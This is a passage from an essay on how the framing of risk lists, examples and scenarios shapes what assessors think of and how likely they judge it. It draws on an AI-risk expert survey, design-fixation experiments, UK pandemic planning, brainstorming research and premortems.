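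The researchers' use of the number is hard to reconcile with these cautions. The paper argues that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary, repeats the argument and puts the 18 risks above 10% at the top of its list of findings. But a probability can be compared with a limit on tolerable risk only if both mean the same thing. The format could determine whether a risk that the experts put at 11% exceeds the limit, though it hardly matters for one they put at 21%.

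An experiment could measure how much the format contributed. The organisers would randomly give half of a new panel the five-level scale and the other half a scale with only "catastrophic" and "anything less", keeping the definition of catastrophe the same. If w is 0.25, the second group's average probabilities of catastrophe should be 7.5 percentage points higher. If the two groups' averages are the same, the five-level scale did not affect them.

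The organisers would have to combine the results for many risks, because a comparison based on one risk would be too imprecise. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks implies that experts' answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points, so splitting the 84 raters into two groups of 42 would leave a margin of error of about 12 points on the difference. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can already count how many experts gave every level 20 points. Some of those experts may have considered the levels equally likely, but if there are very few of them, a strong pull towards equal shares becomes less plausible.

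### AI welfare, a listed risk without a column

The severity scale was itself a set of predefined categories, and none of its ten columns fitted "AI welfare and rights", which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. The risk was rated using the column for human and civil rights instead. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no such risk, but thought that in the remaining case people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming. The scale had no level for this because it counted only human suffering and had a single level for everything above 1 million deaths, up to the end of humanity. Another expert pointed out that people might mistreat AI systems that can suffer, but might also make harmful decisions because they wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer. A third named the neglect of AI welfare as one of the three risks that worried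 them most.

A single average of such answers means very little, because the experts were not rating the same thing. When they rated responsibility, they also disagreed about whether the harm in question was to AI systems or to humans. For this reason, Saeri and colleagues do not endorse the low severity rating. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals, for which the scale had no column either.

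AI welfare needed its own column, and somebody had to notice that before the first round. Asking about it with two levels, or with ten, would not have helped.

### Asking in more than one way

Where the categories do fit, an organiser can guard against partition dependence by using several sets of them. *How Many Alternatives?* surveys strategies for dealing with it and stresses that in many practical situations people can reasonably disagree about how to divide up the possibilities, or cannot list them all. In those situations, no single division is clearly the neutral one.

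Suppose one half of a panel uses five levels and gives catastrophe an average of 8%, while the other half uses two levels and gives it 15.5%. Averaging the two answers gives 11.75%, but both are biased, so comparing them is more useful. They differ by 7.5 points, and the equal shares (20% and 50%) differ by 30 points, so w is 7.5/30, or 0.25. The belief behind both answers is then (8 − 5)/0.75, or 4%. If the two halves had agreed, the organiser could have reported their figure with more confidence.

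The organiser can also ask for a quantity, such as the number of deaths that AI-assisted cyberattacks have only a 1% chance of exceeding, so that the expert has no categories to spread probability over. However, Tversky and Kahneman found that asking for values at a fixed probability tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. The method also works only for harms that people can count, so it would be hard to use for the erosion of democratic norms. If the organiser divides the quantity into intervals and asks for the probability of each, partition dependence can return, since Fox and Clemen found it in continuous quantities too.

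The choice of categories still affects the probabilities when experts can express their uncertainty. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of one figure, and these judgements also depended on how the question divided the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about an event could in principle avoid this by answering "between 0 and 100%" whatever the division.

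Clemen and Ulu developed a correction from their model and have preliminary evidence that it reduces the bias. Under the model, subtracting one reported probability from another can help. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance of more than 1,000 deaths and a 2% chance of more than 1 million. If she is asked about each threshold separately, with two possible answers each time and a w of 0.25, she reports 27.5% and 14%. Both figures include the same 12.5 points from the equal share, which cancel when the analyst subtracts one figure from the other. Dividing the remaining 13.5 points by 0.75 gives 18%, the probability she believes there is of a death toll between the two thresholds.

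The arithmetic works because the example assumes that the model is right and that w is known. Real experts differ in how far they lean towards equal shares, and a correction meant for one can give nonsense for another. With five levels and a w of 0.25, an expert who sincerely gives catastrophe 2% would get a corrected probability of −4%. To correct individual experts' answers, an organiser would therefore have to estimate w for each expert by asking about the same risk in at least two formats.

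## How examples and scenarios narrow what people think of

In the experiments on partition dependence, researchers supplied the categories and people assigned numbers to them. Assessors also have to add their own entries, and reading an existing list can affect which ones they think of. Suppose the restaurant manager reads last year's register before a hazard meeting. It lists a burn from the fryer, a slip by the dishwasher and a cut from the slicer. At the meeting she adds a burn from the grill, a slip on the cellar stairs and a cut from broken glass. These are real hazards, but they are all variations on what she has just read, and she misses other kinds, such as a gas leak.

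Fixation is the tendency of people shown examples to produce ideas that resemble them. It affects which risks the manager thinks of, while anchoring on the 2% her predecessor wrote beside the fryer affects her own estimate, and omission neglect affects how much weight she gives to "all other problems". She could estimate the fryer's risk perfectly and leave a generous allowance for other problems, and still list only burns, slips and cuts.

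### Creatures with tails

Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, asked 94 students to design creatures for an uninhabited planet just like Earth, and toys for a toy company. Students had 20 minutes for each task and could not copy anything that already existed. Before each task, 50 of them looked at three example drawings for 90 seconds while the other 44 sat quietly. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. The example toys all used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity.

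Students who had seen examples and students who had not both produced about three creatures and three toys per person, so the examples did not reduce the number of ideas. But the examples' features appeared, on average, in 24% of the first group's creatures and 11% of the second's. For toys, the percentages were 35% and 22%.

Perhaps the students thought they were supposed to imitate the examples. To test this, Smith and colleagues ran another experiment in which four groups of 20 designed creatures. They told one group that such examples restrict creativity, and asked for ideas as different from the examples as possible. They asked another group for ideas like the examples.

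| Share of creatures with | No examples (first experiment) | Examples (first experiment) | No examples | Examples | Examples, told to differ | Examples, told to resemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antennae | 5% | 17% | 20% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| A tail | 15% | 37% | 16% | 34% | 53% | 62% |
| Four legs | 14% | 19% | 13% | 20% | 22% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 11% | 24% | 16% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

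Students who tried to resemble the examples copied them much more than students given no special instructions, who were therefore probably not trying to imitate them. The instruction to differ from the examples did not help. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that it reduced copying by at most 4 percentage points and may have increased it by as much as 20. The difference between students who saw examples and those who did not (25% against 16%) was in the same direction as before, but fell just short of statistical significance in this smaller experiment.

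Waiting did not clearly help either. In an experiment with 91 students, some designed creatures immediately after seeing the examples and others did so 23 minutes later. The examples raised the average share by 23 points without the delay (42% against 19%) and by 16 points with it (26% against 10%), but the difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. A coffee break between reading the register and holding the hazard meeting may therefore do little good.

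*Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of sixteen mechanical engineering students, raises sampling probability as a more mundane explanation for such overlaps. Some features are so common that people will often produce them without seeing an example. Smith's control groups allow for this, since they show how many tails students draw without any examples. A company whose workshop came up with much the same risks as its register has no control group, so it can't tell from the overlap alone whether the register narrowed the discussion or whether anyone would have named those risks.

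The effect was also fairly small. Students who had seen three creatures with antennae still left antennae off 83% of the creatures they drew. The task also had no correct set of creatures to draw, so the experiments measured how much students copied the examples, not what they missed.

### An example with a part missing

An earlier study by David Jansson and Steven Smith (1991) comes closer to measuring what people miss. It introduced the term "design fixation". *Where next for fixation* (2017) recounts that the term originally meant "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what designers produce. Jansson and Smith asked people to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults.

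People who had seen the picture used its features, including unsuitable ones and ones the instructions had told them to avoid, more often than people who had not seen it. The example measuring cup lacked an overflow device, an important feature for a user who cannot see when the cup is full. Designers who had seen the example tended to leave the device out too.

This result is the most relevant to risk lists because people reproduced a gap. They had seen a cup that looked complete but did not deal with overflow, and they designed something like it, although none of them had read that overflow did not matter. Similarly, a manager whose template for a kitchen assessment has no section on ventilation could fill in every section and still leave ventilation out.

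The participants included only 13 professional engineers, according to Edrawsoft's *Design fixation*, an outline of the experiments. When Purcell and Gero later repeated the experiment, mechanical engineers became fixated on the examples and industrial designers did not. The two groups may have learned different habits in their training, so a result from one profession might not hold for another.

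### Hints that make people forget

Examples could narrow people's ideas by interfering with memory. Smith and colleagues compare them to part-list cues, which are hints taken from the list a person is trying to remember. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and then write down as many as they can remember. Half of the people receive some of the words as hints, and they usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no hints.

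*Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 109 samples with 5,605 participants. In its main analysis, hints lowered recall of the remaining words by 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.67) across the 47 samples that compared separate groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with hints did worse than about 71% of people without them. In 49 samples that tested the same people with and without hints, the effect was 0.45 standard deviations, which fell to 0.36 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. Experimenters have found the effect with as few as four hints.

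A common explanation is that the hints compete with the other words, because each time someone searches her memory, the words she has just read come back first. The manager who has read "fryer fire" may keep returning to the fryer when trying to think of another fire.

But she is drawing on general knowledge, not remembering words she studied five minutes ago, and the results for general knowledge are mixed. Pepe and colleagues describe one study in which naming some of the US states did not significantly hurt people's recall of the others, and another in which it did. In a study that covered topics from planets to Pixar films, hints hurt recall for some topics and helped it for others. In the one study that tested hints from a different category, they did not interfere with general knowledge. This suggests that a list of fires would mainly make it harder to think of other fires, and would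 not stop anyone from thinking of rats.

The effect can also reverse when people recall words half an hour or more after studying them. Hints then sometimes help, perhaps because they bring back the situation in which people learned the words. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (2018) argues that hints set off both harmful and beneficial mechanisms. Seeing "boiler" on a list, for example, could help a manager remember the rest of a gas safety course taken three years ago.

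### When examples help

People can fixate on familiar ideas even when nobody gives them examples. George and Wiley (2020), in *Need Something Different?*, describe a default tendency to rely too heavily on such ideas. Thomas Ward, one of the researchers in the creature experiments, had earlier found that people who chose to start from a particular animal on Earth, without being shown one, drew less innovative creatures than those who did not. A manager who is given no examples also starts from something, probably the last accident she saw. Examples are useful if they help her think of risks beyond it.

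What the examples have in common therefore matters. Smith's creatures shared three features, which gave students a pattern to follow. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed students examples whose shared features all related to hostility, and the students' own creatures had hostile features that appeared in none of the examples. Similarly, a register full of mistakes by cooks might lead the manager to look for more mistakes by cooks, even if no two entries are alike. A register that listed a burst pipe, a forged invoice and a nut allergy would give her less of a pattern to follow.

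A more abstract prompt, such as "things that burn fuel", may help for a similar reason, since it does not supply a particular fire to compete with the others. This is an extrapolation from the research on memory, because the experiments described here did not compare abstract prompts with concrete examples. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Formulating or Fixating*, found that the effects of examples on problem solving also varied with the design of the interface that presented them.

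The evidence on timing complicates the advice to write down one's own ideas before opening the checklist. Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) found that *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*. In *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, Smith argues that the first ideas people consider can also limit the ones that follow. The manager's own first three hazards could therefore narrow her thinking just as the register does.

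There is still a good case for the advice. An artist can improve a drawing by borrowing from an example, but an assessor is trying to make a list more complete, and a borrowed entry adds nothing new. Five members of staff who write separately will probably start from different places and get stuck in different places, whereas they may all get stuck in the same place if they read the register first. Smith also suggests returning to an unsolved problem in a new context, which the manager could do by writing half her list in the office and half in the storeroom.

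### Scenarios that add up to 158%

Organisations use scenarios, which are stories about how events might unfold, to get people to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring political experts' predictions, tested how scenarios affect experts' probabilities by having them work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should for a complete set of separate outcomes. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% (Econlib, 2006).

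Tetlock's explanation is that people fill a vague possibility with detail. They might imagine that Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta moves toward joining the United States. Each story is vivid and plausible, and it becomes hard to keep the alternatives in mind. As with other imagined events, picturing each outcome makes it seem more likely, and people do not lower their estimates of the other outcomes to compensate.

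Adding a step to a story may well make it more convincing, but it can never make it more likely. If Quebec has a 10% chance of seceding, and each of the two later steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

An organiser could scale the answers back down to a total of 100%, but the distortion would remain. In an invented example, an expert first gives 80% to a united Canada, 15% to Quebec leaving alone, and 5% to a general break-up. After the exercise she gives 70%, 48% and 40%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 44%, 30% and 25%, which total 100% apart from rounding. The break-up is now rated five times as likely as it was at first, although she has learned nothing new about Canada.

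The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence of error than the 158% total, which is wrong whatever happens in Canada, because an event that did not happen may still have been fairly likely. Tetlock's exercise also covered only two countries.

The experts who made the largest errors were specialists on the topic whom Tetlock called "foxes", people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes are usually the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, tended to dismiss the odd scenarios and so did not inflate their probabilities. This is a problem for risk panels, because organisers would want to invite open-minded specialists.

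Scenarios may nevertheless be good for finding risks. Tetlock's figures cover the probabilities experts gave, not whether the experts thought of more outcomes than before. An expert who had never considered Alberta leaving has learned something by considering it, even if she then puts its probability far too high. An organiser can keep this benefit by using scenarios only to list the risks, and later asking for probabilities that total 100% across a fixed set of outcomes. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament trained people both to generate new futures and to check that their probabilities did not total more than 100%.

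### British pandemic planning before 2020

Unlike Tetlock's experts, who considered many scenarios, British officials preparing for a pandemic relied largely on one. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concludes that the United Kingdom "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government had planned for influenza for years, and its only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, dealt with just one type of pandemic. Officials virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

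The government assesses national risks in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Assessors described each risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version of the event that is severe but still plausible enough to plan for. The two relevant entries in the 2017 register were pandemic influenza, with a worst case of up to 750,000 deaths, and emerging infectious diseases, with a worst case of several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths.

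The register did include new diseases, but one entry combined influenza with spread across the whole country, and the other combined an unfamiliar disease with limited spread. Neither described Covid-19, an unfamiliar disease that spread across the whole country. An expert could similarly rate "weapons and cyberattacks" without considering the dangerous part of the category.

Officials could imagine a coronavirus outbreak. In 2016, Public Health England, then the national public health agency, held an exercise called Alice about an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. But the government based its strategy on a different scenario.

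### How one scenario shaped the plan

NHS Providers (2024), a body that represents health service trusts, lists the flaws the Inquiry found in the risk assessment. The first two are that planners relied heavily on the influenza scenario and that they concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. These flaws may be connected, because influenza passes from one person to the next within a few days, which leaves little time to trace and isolate contacts. Someone who plans for influenza can sensibly assume that most of the country will be exposed, and spend the money on hospital beds and antiviral drugs.

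Hallett found a "damaging absence of focus" on the measures a pandemic would require, particularly a system for testing, tracing and isolating people that could expand quickly. This resembles the measuring cup without an overflow device, because planners had a detailed example that gave little prominence to tracing, and their plan gave it little prominence too.

The resemblance does not show that the same psychology was at work. Jansson and Smith had a control group that saw no example, but there is no equivalent comparison for Britain, such as a government that planned without an influenza scenario. Organisations also stick to existing plans for reasons unrelated to memory, and changing Britain's strategy would have taken staff and money. Hallett adds that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissent and that "groupthink" often undermined their advice. An official who thought of a coronavirus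 pandemic might have had no good way to get it into the plan.

### Hidden, rated low, or left undone

One alternative to the claim that the list hid the risk is that the list included it but rated it too low. The figure of 100 deaths supports this, since it gave ministers little reason to spend much on new diseases. But that figure was a forecast for an outbreak that stays small, and it may have been a reasonable one. The error was to let that outbreak represent every disease other than influenza. One could call this a bad rating for the heading or a missing scenario beneath it. Either way, the remedy is to add a scenario in which an unfamiliar disease spreads widely, which more data on small outbreaks would not have supplied.

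Strong evidence supports the other rival explanation, that officials knew what was wrong and did not fix it. According to Pulse Today's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic*, the Inquiry found that repeated exercises had identified shortages of protective equipment, testing and contact tracing provision, and spare capacity in the health service. The government's experience of swine flu had also given it a false sense of security. These weaknesses were recorded years before 2020, so no list was keeping officials from seeing them.

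Hallett concludes that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, "let alone" the one that struck, and that public services were running close to capacity even in normal times. This suggests that the country would have struggled even with influenza, the disease it had planned for, so a better scenario would not have been enough. It might have made the biggest difference to testing and tracing, where the case for action depended most on which disease planners had in mind.

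It is harder to tell whether money or attention was lacking. Hallett acknowledges that politicians have to weigh preparing for an event that may never happen against other demands on public money. An exercise report that recommends more protective equipment shows that officials knew about the shortage, but not whether a minister read the report and refused to pay, or never saw it.

The case suggests that when a register gives each risk only one scenario, planners can treat that scenario as the whole risk and prepare for its details. It is poor evidence for the broader idea that lists make risks unthinkable, because people did think of a coronavirus outbreak and found many of the weaknesses that the real one later exposed.

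### What changed in the register

The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. It also asked for assessments of how to prevent an emergency, how several risks might combine, how long-term risks interact with short-term ones, and how each risk would affect vulnerable people. The UK Government (2025) agreed in its response that its approach to risk assessment needed continual improvement, and described changes it had already made. Officials now update the classified assessment several times a year as the risks or the evidence change, and the government says it has brought in more outside challenge. In August 2023 it published its most detailed public register so far, which replaced the entry for pandemic influenza with one for a pandemic of any kind.

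More frequent updates should keep the ratings current, but they do not add a missing scenario unless somebody proposes it. The wider entry addresses what went wrong more directly, because it now covers a new coronavirus. It could still fail in the same way if planners illustrate it with a single respiratory disease, since an infection spread by water or insect bites would need different equipment and advice to the public.

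The government also can't simply add scenarios and rate each one separately. If officials behave like Tetlock's experts, the probabilities they give ten vivid pandemics will add up to far more than their earlier single estimate for a pandemic. They could instead estimate the chance of a pandemic once and use the ten scenarios to find preparations that would help in most of them. A tracing system that helps in seven of the ten would be worth building even if nobody knows which of the seven is most likely.

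## Brainstorming, premortems and other ways to find more risks

Britain's new pandemic entry is broad enough to include an infection that spreads by water, but planners will prepare for one only if somebody thinks of it. The fourth premise of the argument against lists is that assessors would find more of the missing risks if they worked without the list or used another method. Testing this premise requires finding out how many risks people think of without a list, and whether brainstorming, premortems or other methods help them find more.

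The results of experiments on these methods depend heavily on what researchers measure. Most experiments count ideas, some also assess whether the ideas are relevant or important, and very few check them against a record of what was true. For example, a restaurant manager who writes down "grill burn", "fryer burn" and "oven burn" has three ideas but only one kind of accident. If she adds "gas leak", the idea is new, and it is relevant because her kitchen has a boiler, but only an engineer can tell her whether the boiler is leaking.

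### What people produce from a blank page

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. Each of these objectives implies a risk that the decision will fail to deliver it. The students then read a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that applied to them, and marked which of those they had already written down.

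Across three studies, students ticked about 14 objectives each but had thought of fewer than half of them beforehand. They often left out important ones. In the second study, 35% had omitted the objective they ranked first a week later, and 79% had omitted at least one of their top five. Students in the third study were choosing an internship at the time, had a week to think, and got a reminder partway through. They still wrote down, on average, only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked.

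The participants probably didn't tick extra boxes just to look thorough, because they rated the objectives they had omitted almost as highly as their own, with an average of 6.8 compared with 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave a bogus objective that the researchers had slipped in only 2.9.

Keeney had seen the same thing at Seagate, a maker of disk drives, when he interviewed 12 executives about the aims of its new software company. Each interview took about an hour, and the executives could correct and extend their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives and agreed that the combined list described the company's aims. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

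A student is the best authority on what she wants, so her tick can be taken as correct, but a manager who ticks "gas leak" on a checklist has only recognised a possibility. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980), a report on three years of experiments for the US Navy, describes a task with answers the researchers could check. Participants saw some of the courses a University of Oklahoma student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The researchers used 166,858 enrolment records to calculate the probability that each list contained the true major. A list of every major with at least a 2% chance would have scored 89%. Undergraduates averaged 48% and the university's own curriculum advisers 51%.

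In the same laboratory, Mehle compared professional mechanics with students who knew something about cars in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*. Both groups read descriptions of faulty cars and thought aloud about the cause. They named about 3.4 possible faults per car on average, with almost no difference between mechanics and students. Their pooled lists contained 17.8 faults per car, and Mehle estimated that 21.5 were possible, so the average participant named about 19% of the pooled faults and 16% of the estimated total. The study could not measure how likely each fault was, so the short lists don't show that the mechanics were bad at their job. A mechanic who stops after the three most common causes may be right most of the time.

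The participants' overconfidence is more worrying, because people who believe their list is nearly complete have little reason to keep looking. Each participant estimated the probability that the true fault was on their own list. If all these estimates had been correct, the faults on the pooled list would have had a combined probability of 5.04, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

More time did not help much in another experiment from Oklahoma. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their department could keep attracting good graduate students. They averaged about 30 suggestions in the first session, which typically lasted about 90 minutes, and only 2.3 more during the following week, although they had log books for recording ideas. Without duplicates, the average student had 26 suggestions, and the whole group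 had 180. Undergraduates in an earlier study had averaged 12, but on a different problem. The graduates also did better than undergraduates on a second problem, where their expertise was of little use, and scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. They may therefore owe their longer lists to a talent for producing ideas rather than to knowledge of the subject. Engelmann and Gettys also cite a 1982 study in which paying people substantial sums improved neither the number nor the quality of their ideas.

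Gettys and colleagues then tested what a list would add. They asked students which majors each course on its own suggested, pooled the answers in a computer, and programmed it to display the majors that fitted several of a student's courses. New participants made their own lists, then saw the display and could add to them. The chance that the list included the true major rose from 48% to 57% for undergraduates and from 51% to 60% for advisers. Majors that participants had thought of but the display lacked contributed less than one percentage point to that chance.

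That result is some evidence against the fourth premise, because people working without a list thought of almost nothing that was missing from a list pooled from many other people. But the students at Oklahoma all chose from the same catalogue of majors, whereas each kitchen has its own layout. The manager can see things that the people who wrote her checklist cannot, such as a boiler that vents through the storeroom. For a new technology, there may also be nobody with enough experience to contribute to a pooled list. And since participants made their own lists before they saw the display, the experiment cannot show whether seeing it first would have kept them from thinking of anything else.

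### Prompts that recover what people missed

Hazard meetings often end with someone asking whether the group has missed anything. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, compared this question with several alternatives. They asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship, and the students listed 6.4 each on average. They then randomly gave each student one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can think of more with little extra effort.

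| Prompt after the first list | Students who added anything | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| "Review your list", with no warning | 20% | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 88% | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 87% | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 94% | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 87% | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 81% | 3.56 |

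Four out of five students who only reviewed their lists added nothing, though the other groups' results suggest that most of them could have. The warning multiplied the average by five. But in the car experiment, warning students that the diagram was incomplete did not get them to give enough points to "all other problems". This may be because it is easier to respond to a warning by writing down another item than by guessing how much weight to give items nobody has named.

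Students who had to add at least nine objectives added about five, so they did not simply pad their lists to reach the target. Across all six groups, students rated the added objectives almost as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9), though they were judging their own work. A manager who has to find nine more hazards may list some silly ones, but she can quickly cross them out.

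In another of the 2010 experiments, headings produced longer lists without better coverage. Students who listed their objectives under five headings, such as "professional costs" and "personal benefits", wrote 12.7 on average, compared with 9.2 for students who started with a blank page. But when they saw the master list, students in both groups found that they had missed an average of 7.9 relevant objectives. Students who started from four examples missed 10.8, which is consistent with the research on fixation.

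Bond and colleagues believe that people miss objectives partly because they think too narrowly and stay within one or two categories. In one of the 2008 studies, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in the fullest of their four categories and 0.58 in the emptiest. This is weak evidence of narrow thinking, because a rough calculation suggests that students who picked at random from their relevant objectives would have averaged about 2.4 and 0.6.

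Gettys and colleagues had more success with a prompt that asked for a different interpretation of the facts. Participants had to guess what a place might be, knowing that it had unusual smells, that people stayed only briefly, and that it opened only during business hours. Those who first heard the suggestion "bakery" tended to think of restaurants and flower shops, while those who heard "dump" thought more of chemical plants and public toilets. Other participants had to come up with a place that fitted the facts "for another reason", and among those who managed it the bias almost disappeared. They produced more of the less obvious ideas but fewer of the obvious ones, as if they had a limit on how many they were willing to write.

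A prompt can also improve a list without lengthening it. In a 2008 dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors’ Identification*, Simon asked auditors how a company might be committing fraud. Some first had to connect the warning signs and odd figures to what the managers wanted. For example, a company may have raised its customers' credit limits without setting aside more money for bad debts. An auditor who remembers that the managers want another year of rising profits may realise they could be recording sales to customers who will never pay.

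Auditors with this prompt identified more of the risks that pointed to the actual fraud in the case, but no more risks in total. Those who identified more relevant risks also planned more checks that could expose the fraud, while those who identified more irrelevant risks planned more useless checks. Better auditors may simply be better at both identifying risks and planning checks, but the second finding is a reason not to judge a method by how many risks it produces. Irrelevant risks do little harm only if someone removes them from the list before inspectors spend time on them.

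### Brainstorming together and apart

In a book that made brainstorming popular, Alex Osborn told groups to aim for as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on one another's suggestions and hold back criticism. He claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later. They had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then combined the lists of people who had worked alone into "nominal groups" of four, counting each repeated idea once. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18, and there was no difference in the other four, all of which used groups of two.

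The results for quality depend on the measure. Nominal groups did better in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but that total rises with the number of ideas. Studies that measured average quality or counted good or original ideas had no consistent result. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) combined the earlier research statistically in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* and concluded that real groups did worse in both quantity and quality. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

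Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for why people produce fewer ideas in a group than alone. They might leave the work to others, fear what the others will think, or lose ideas while waiting for a turn to speak. In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys in Tübingen had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the researchers to assess them individually, and others only collectively. The boys produced more ideas when they expected individual assessment, but those in groups still produced far fewer than those working alone. Fear of evaluation reduced the output of people working alone, though a further experiment cast doubt on it as the main reason groups did worse. When the researchers varied the waiting directly, they found that it accounted for most of the loss.

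Brainstorming groups usually run out of ideas well before the session ends, so a shortage of speaking time is not the problem. But someone who has to wait her turn may forget her idea or decide that it no longer seems relevant, and listening to others may interrupt her own thinking. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of research on such groups, adds that other people's ideas can also stimulate new ones. A group might get that benefit without the waiting if its members write their ideas down and pass them round.

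In risk assessment, finding the right possibilities matters more than finding many. In the task with students' majors, people working alone had a 33.5% chance of listing the true major, groups of four that met had a 42.7% chance, and pooled lists from four people who worked alone had a 54.0% chance. Pooling four separate lists therefore raised the chance by 20.5 percentage points, and meeting reduced that gain by 11.3 points. A group of four that met did about as well as 1.8 people working separately.

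Pooling has limits too. If four people thought of majors independently, the chance that at least one of them would think of a given major would be roughly 80% (1 − 0.665⁴). The actual figure was 54%, because they tended to think of the same majors. Gettys and colleagues found that adding more people usually stopped helping once a group had between 15 and 20. A restaurant would probably gain more from asking a cook, a cleaner and a gas engineer than from asking three cooks.

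Some evidence supports brainstorming among auditors, whose professional standards require them to work out where a client's fraud could be. Simon cites a 2007 study in which Carpenter found that brainstorming helped auditors recognise fraud risks. To decide whether brainstorming meetings are worthwhile, an audit firm should compare the risks a team finds with the pooled notes of the same number of auditors working alone. Comparing a team with one auditor doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having more people.

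Bond and colleagues recommend that people make private lists, try to double them, and only then meet. At the meeting, each person reads out one item at a time, and the final list includes everyone's items and any that come up in discussion. If there is a template, it comes last. The group can still lose good entries when it chooses which to keep. According to *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, people choosing among their own ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. Participants in a workshop who collect 50 risks and vote for ten may similarly discard the unusual risks that the workshop was meant to find.

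### Premortems

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The restaurant's staff might do this before refitting the kitchen. The organiser asks them to imagine that a year has passed and the new kitchen has closed after a serious accident. Everyone spends five minutes writing an account of what happened. They then take turns reading out one cause at a time until nobody has a new one, and the organiser records them all. Finally, the staff decide which causes to investigate and what to change in the plan.

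When people in an ordinary meeting are asked whether anything could go wrong, they can say no. In a premortem, the organiser tells them that the plan has failed and they have to explain why. This instruction resembles the warning that Bond and colleagues gave their students. People write their explanations privately, so they don't have to wait for a turn to speak. Staff may also find it easier to criticise the owner's plan when the exercise requires it, which could help in an organisation with the kind of groupthink that the Covid-19 Inquiry described.

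These reasons to expect more ideas from a premortem do not depend on the story about the future. To test whether the story matters, an organiser could split the staff into three equal groups and have everyone write alone for five minutes. The first group would explain an imagined failure as if it had already happened, the second would list what might go wrong, and the third would also list what might go wrong, but after a warning that most people miss half the risks. If the first and third groups did equally well, the benefit would come from telling people that there are more risks to find.

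The organiser should also ask an experienced inspector to mark the causes that apply to this kitchen, without saying who wrote what. A story about a serious accident could make people think of fires and explosions and overlook the slow build-up of grease in a duct. It may also inflate their estimates of how likely those accidents are, as scenarios did with Tetlock's experts, so the group should estimate probabilities on another day.

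### Guide words

Chemical engineers use a more systematic method called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team divides a plant into small sections and states what each is meant to do. It then combines a fixed set of guide words, such as "none", "more", "less" and "reverse", with properties such as flow, temperature and pressure. Each combination describes a departure from the design, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what would prevent it.

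The restaurant's boiler can serve as an example. Its flue is meant to carry exhaust fumes from the boiler to the open air.

| Guide word applied to flow | Possible cause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | A bird's nest blocks the flue | Carbon monoxide collects in the storeroom |
| More | Strong wind pulls too much air through the boiler | The flame goes out, and gas escapes if the safety valve also fails |
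| Reverse | A powerful new extractor fan over the stove draws air into the building through the flue | Fumes come back into the storeroom |

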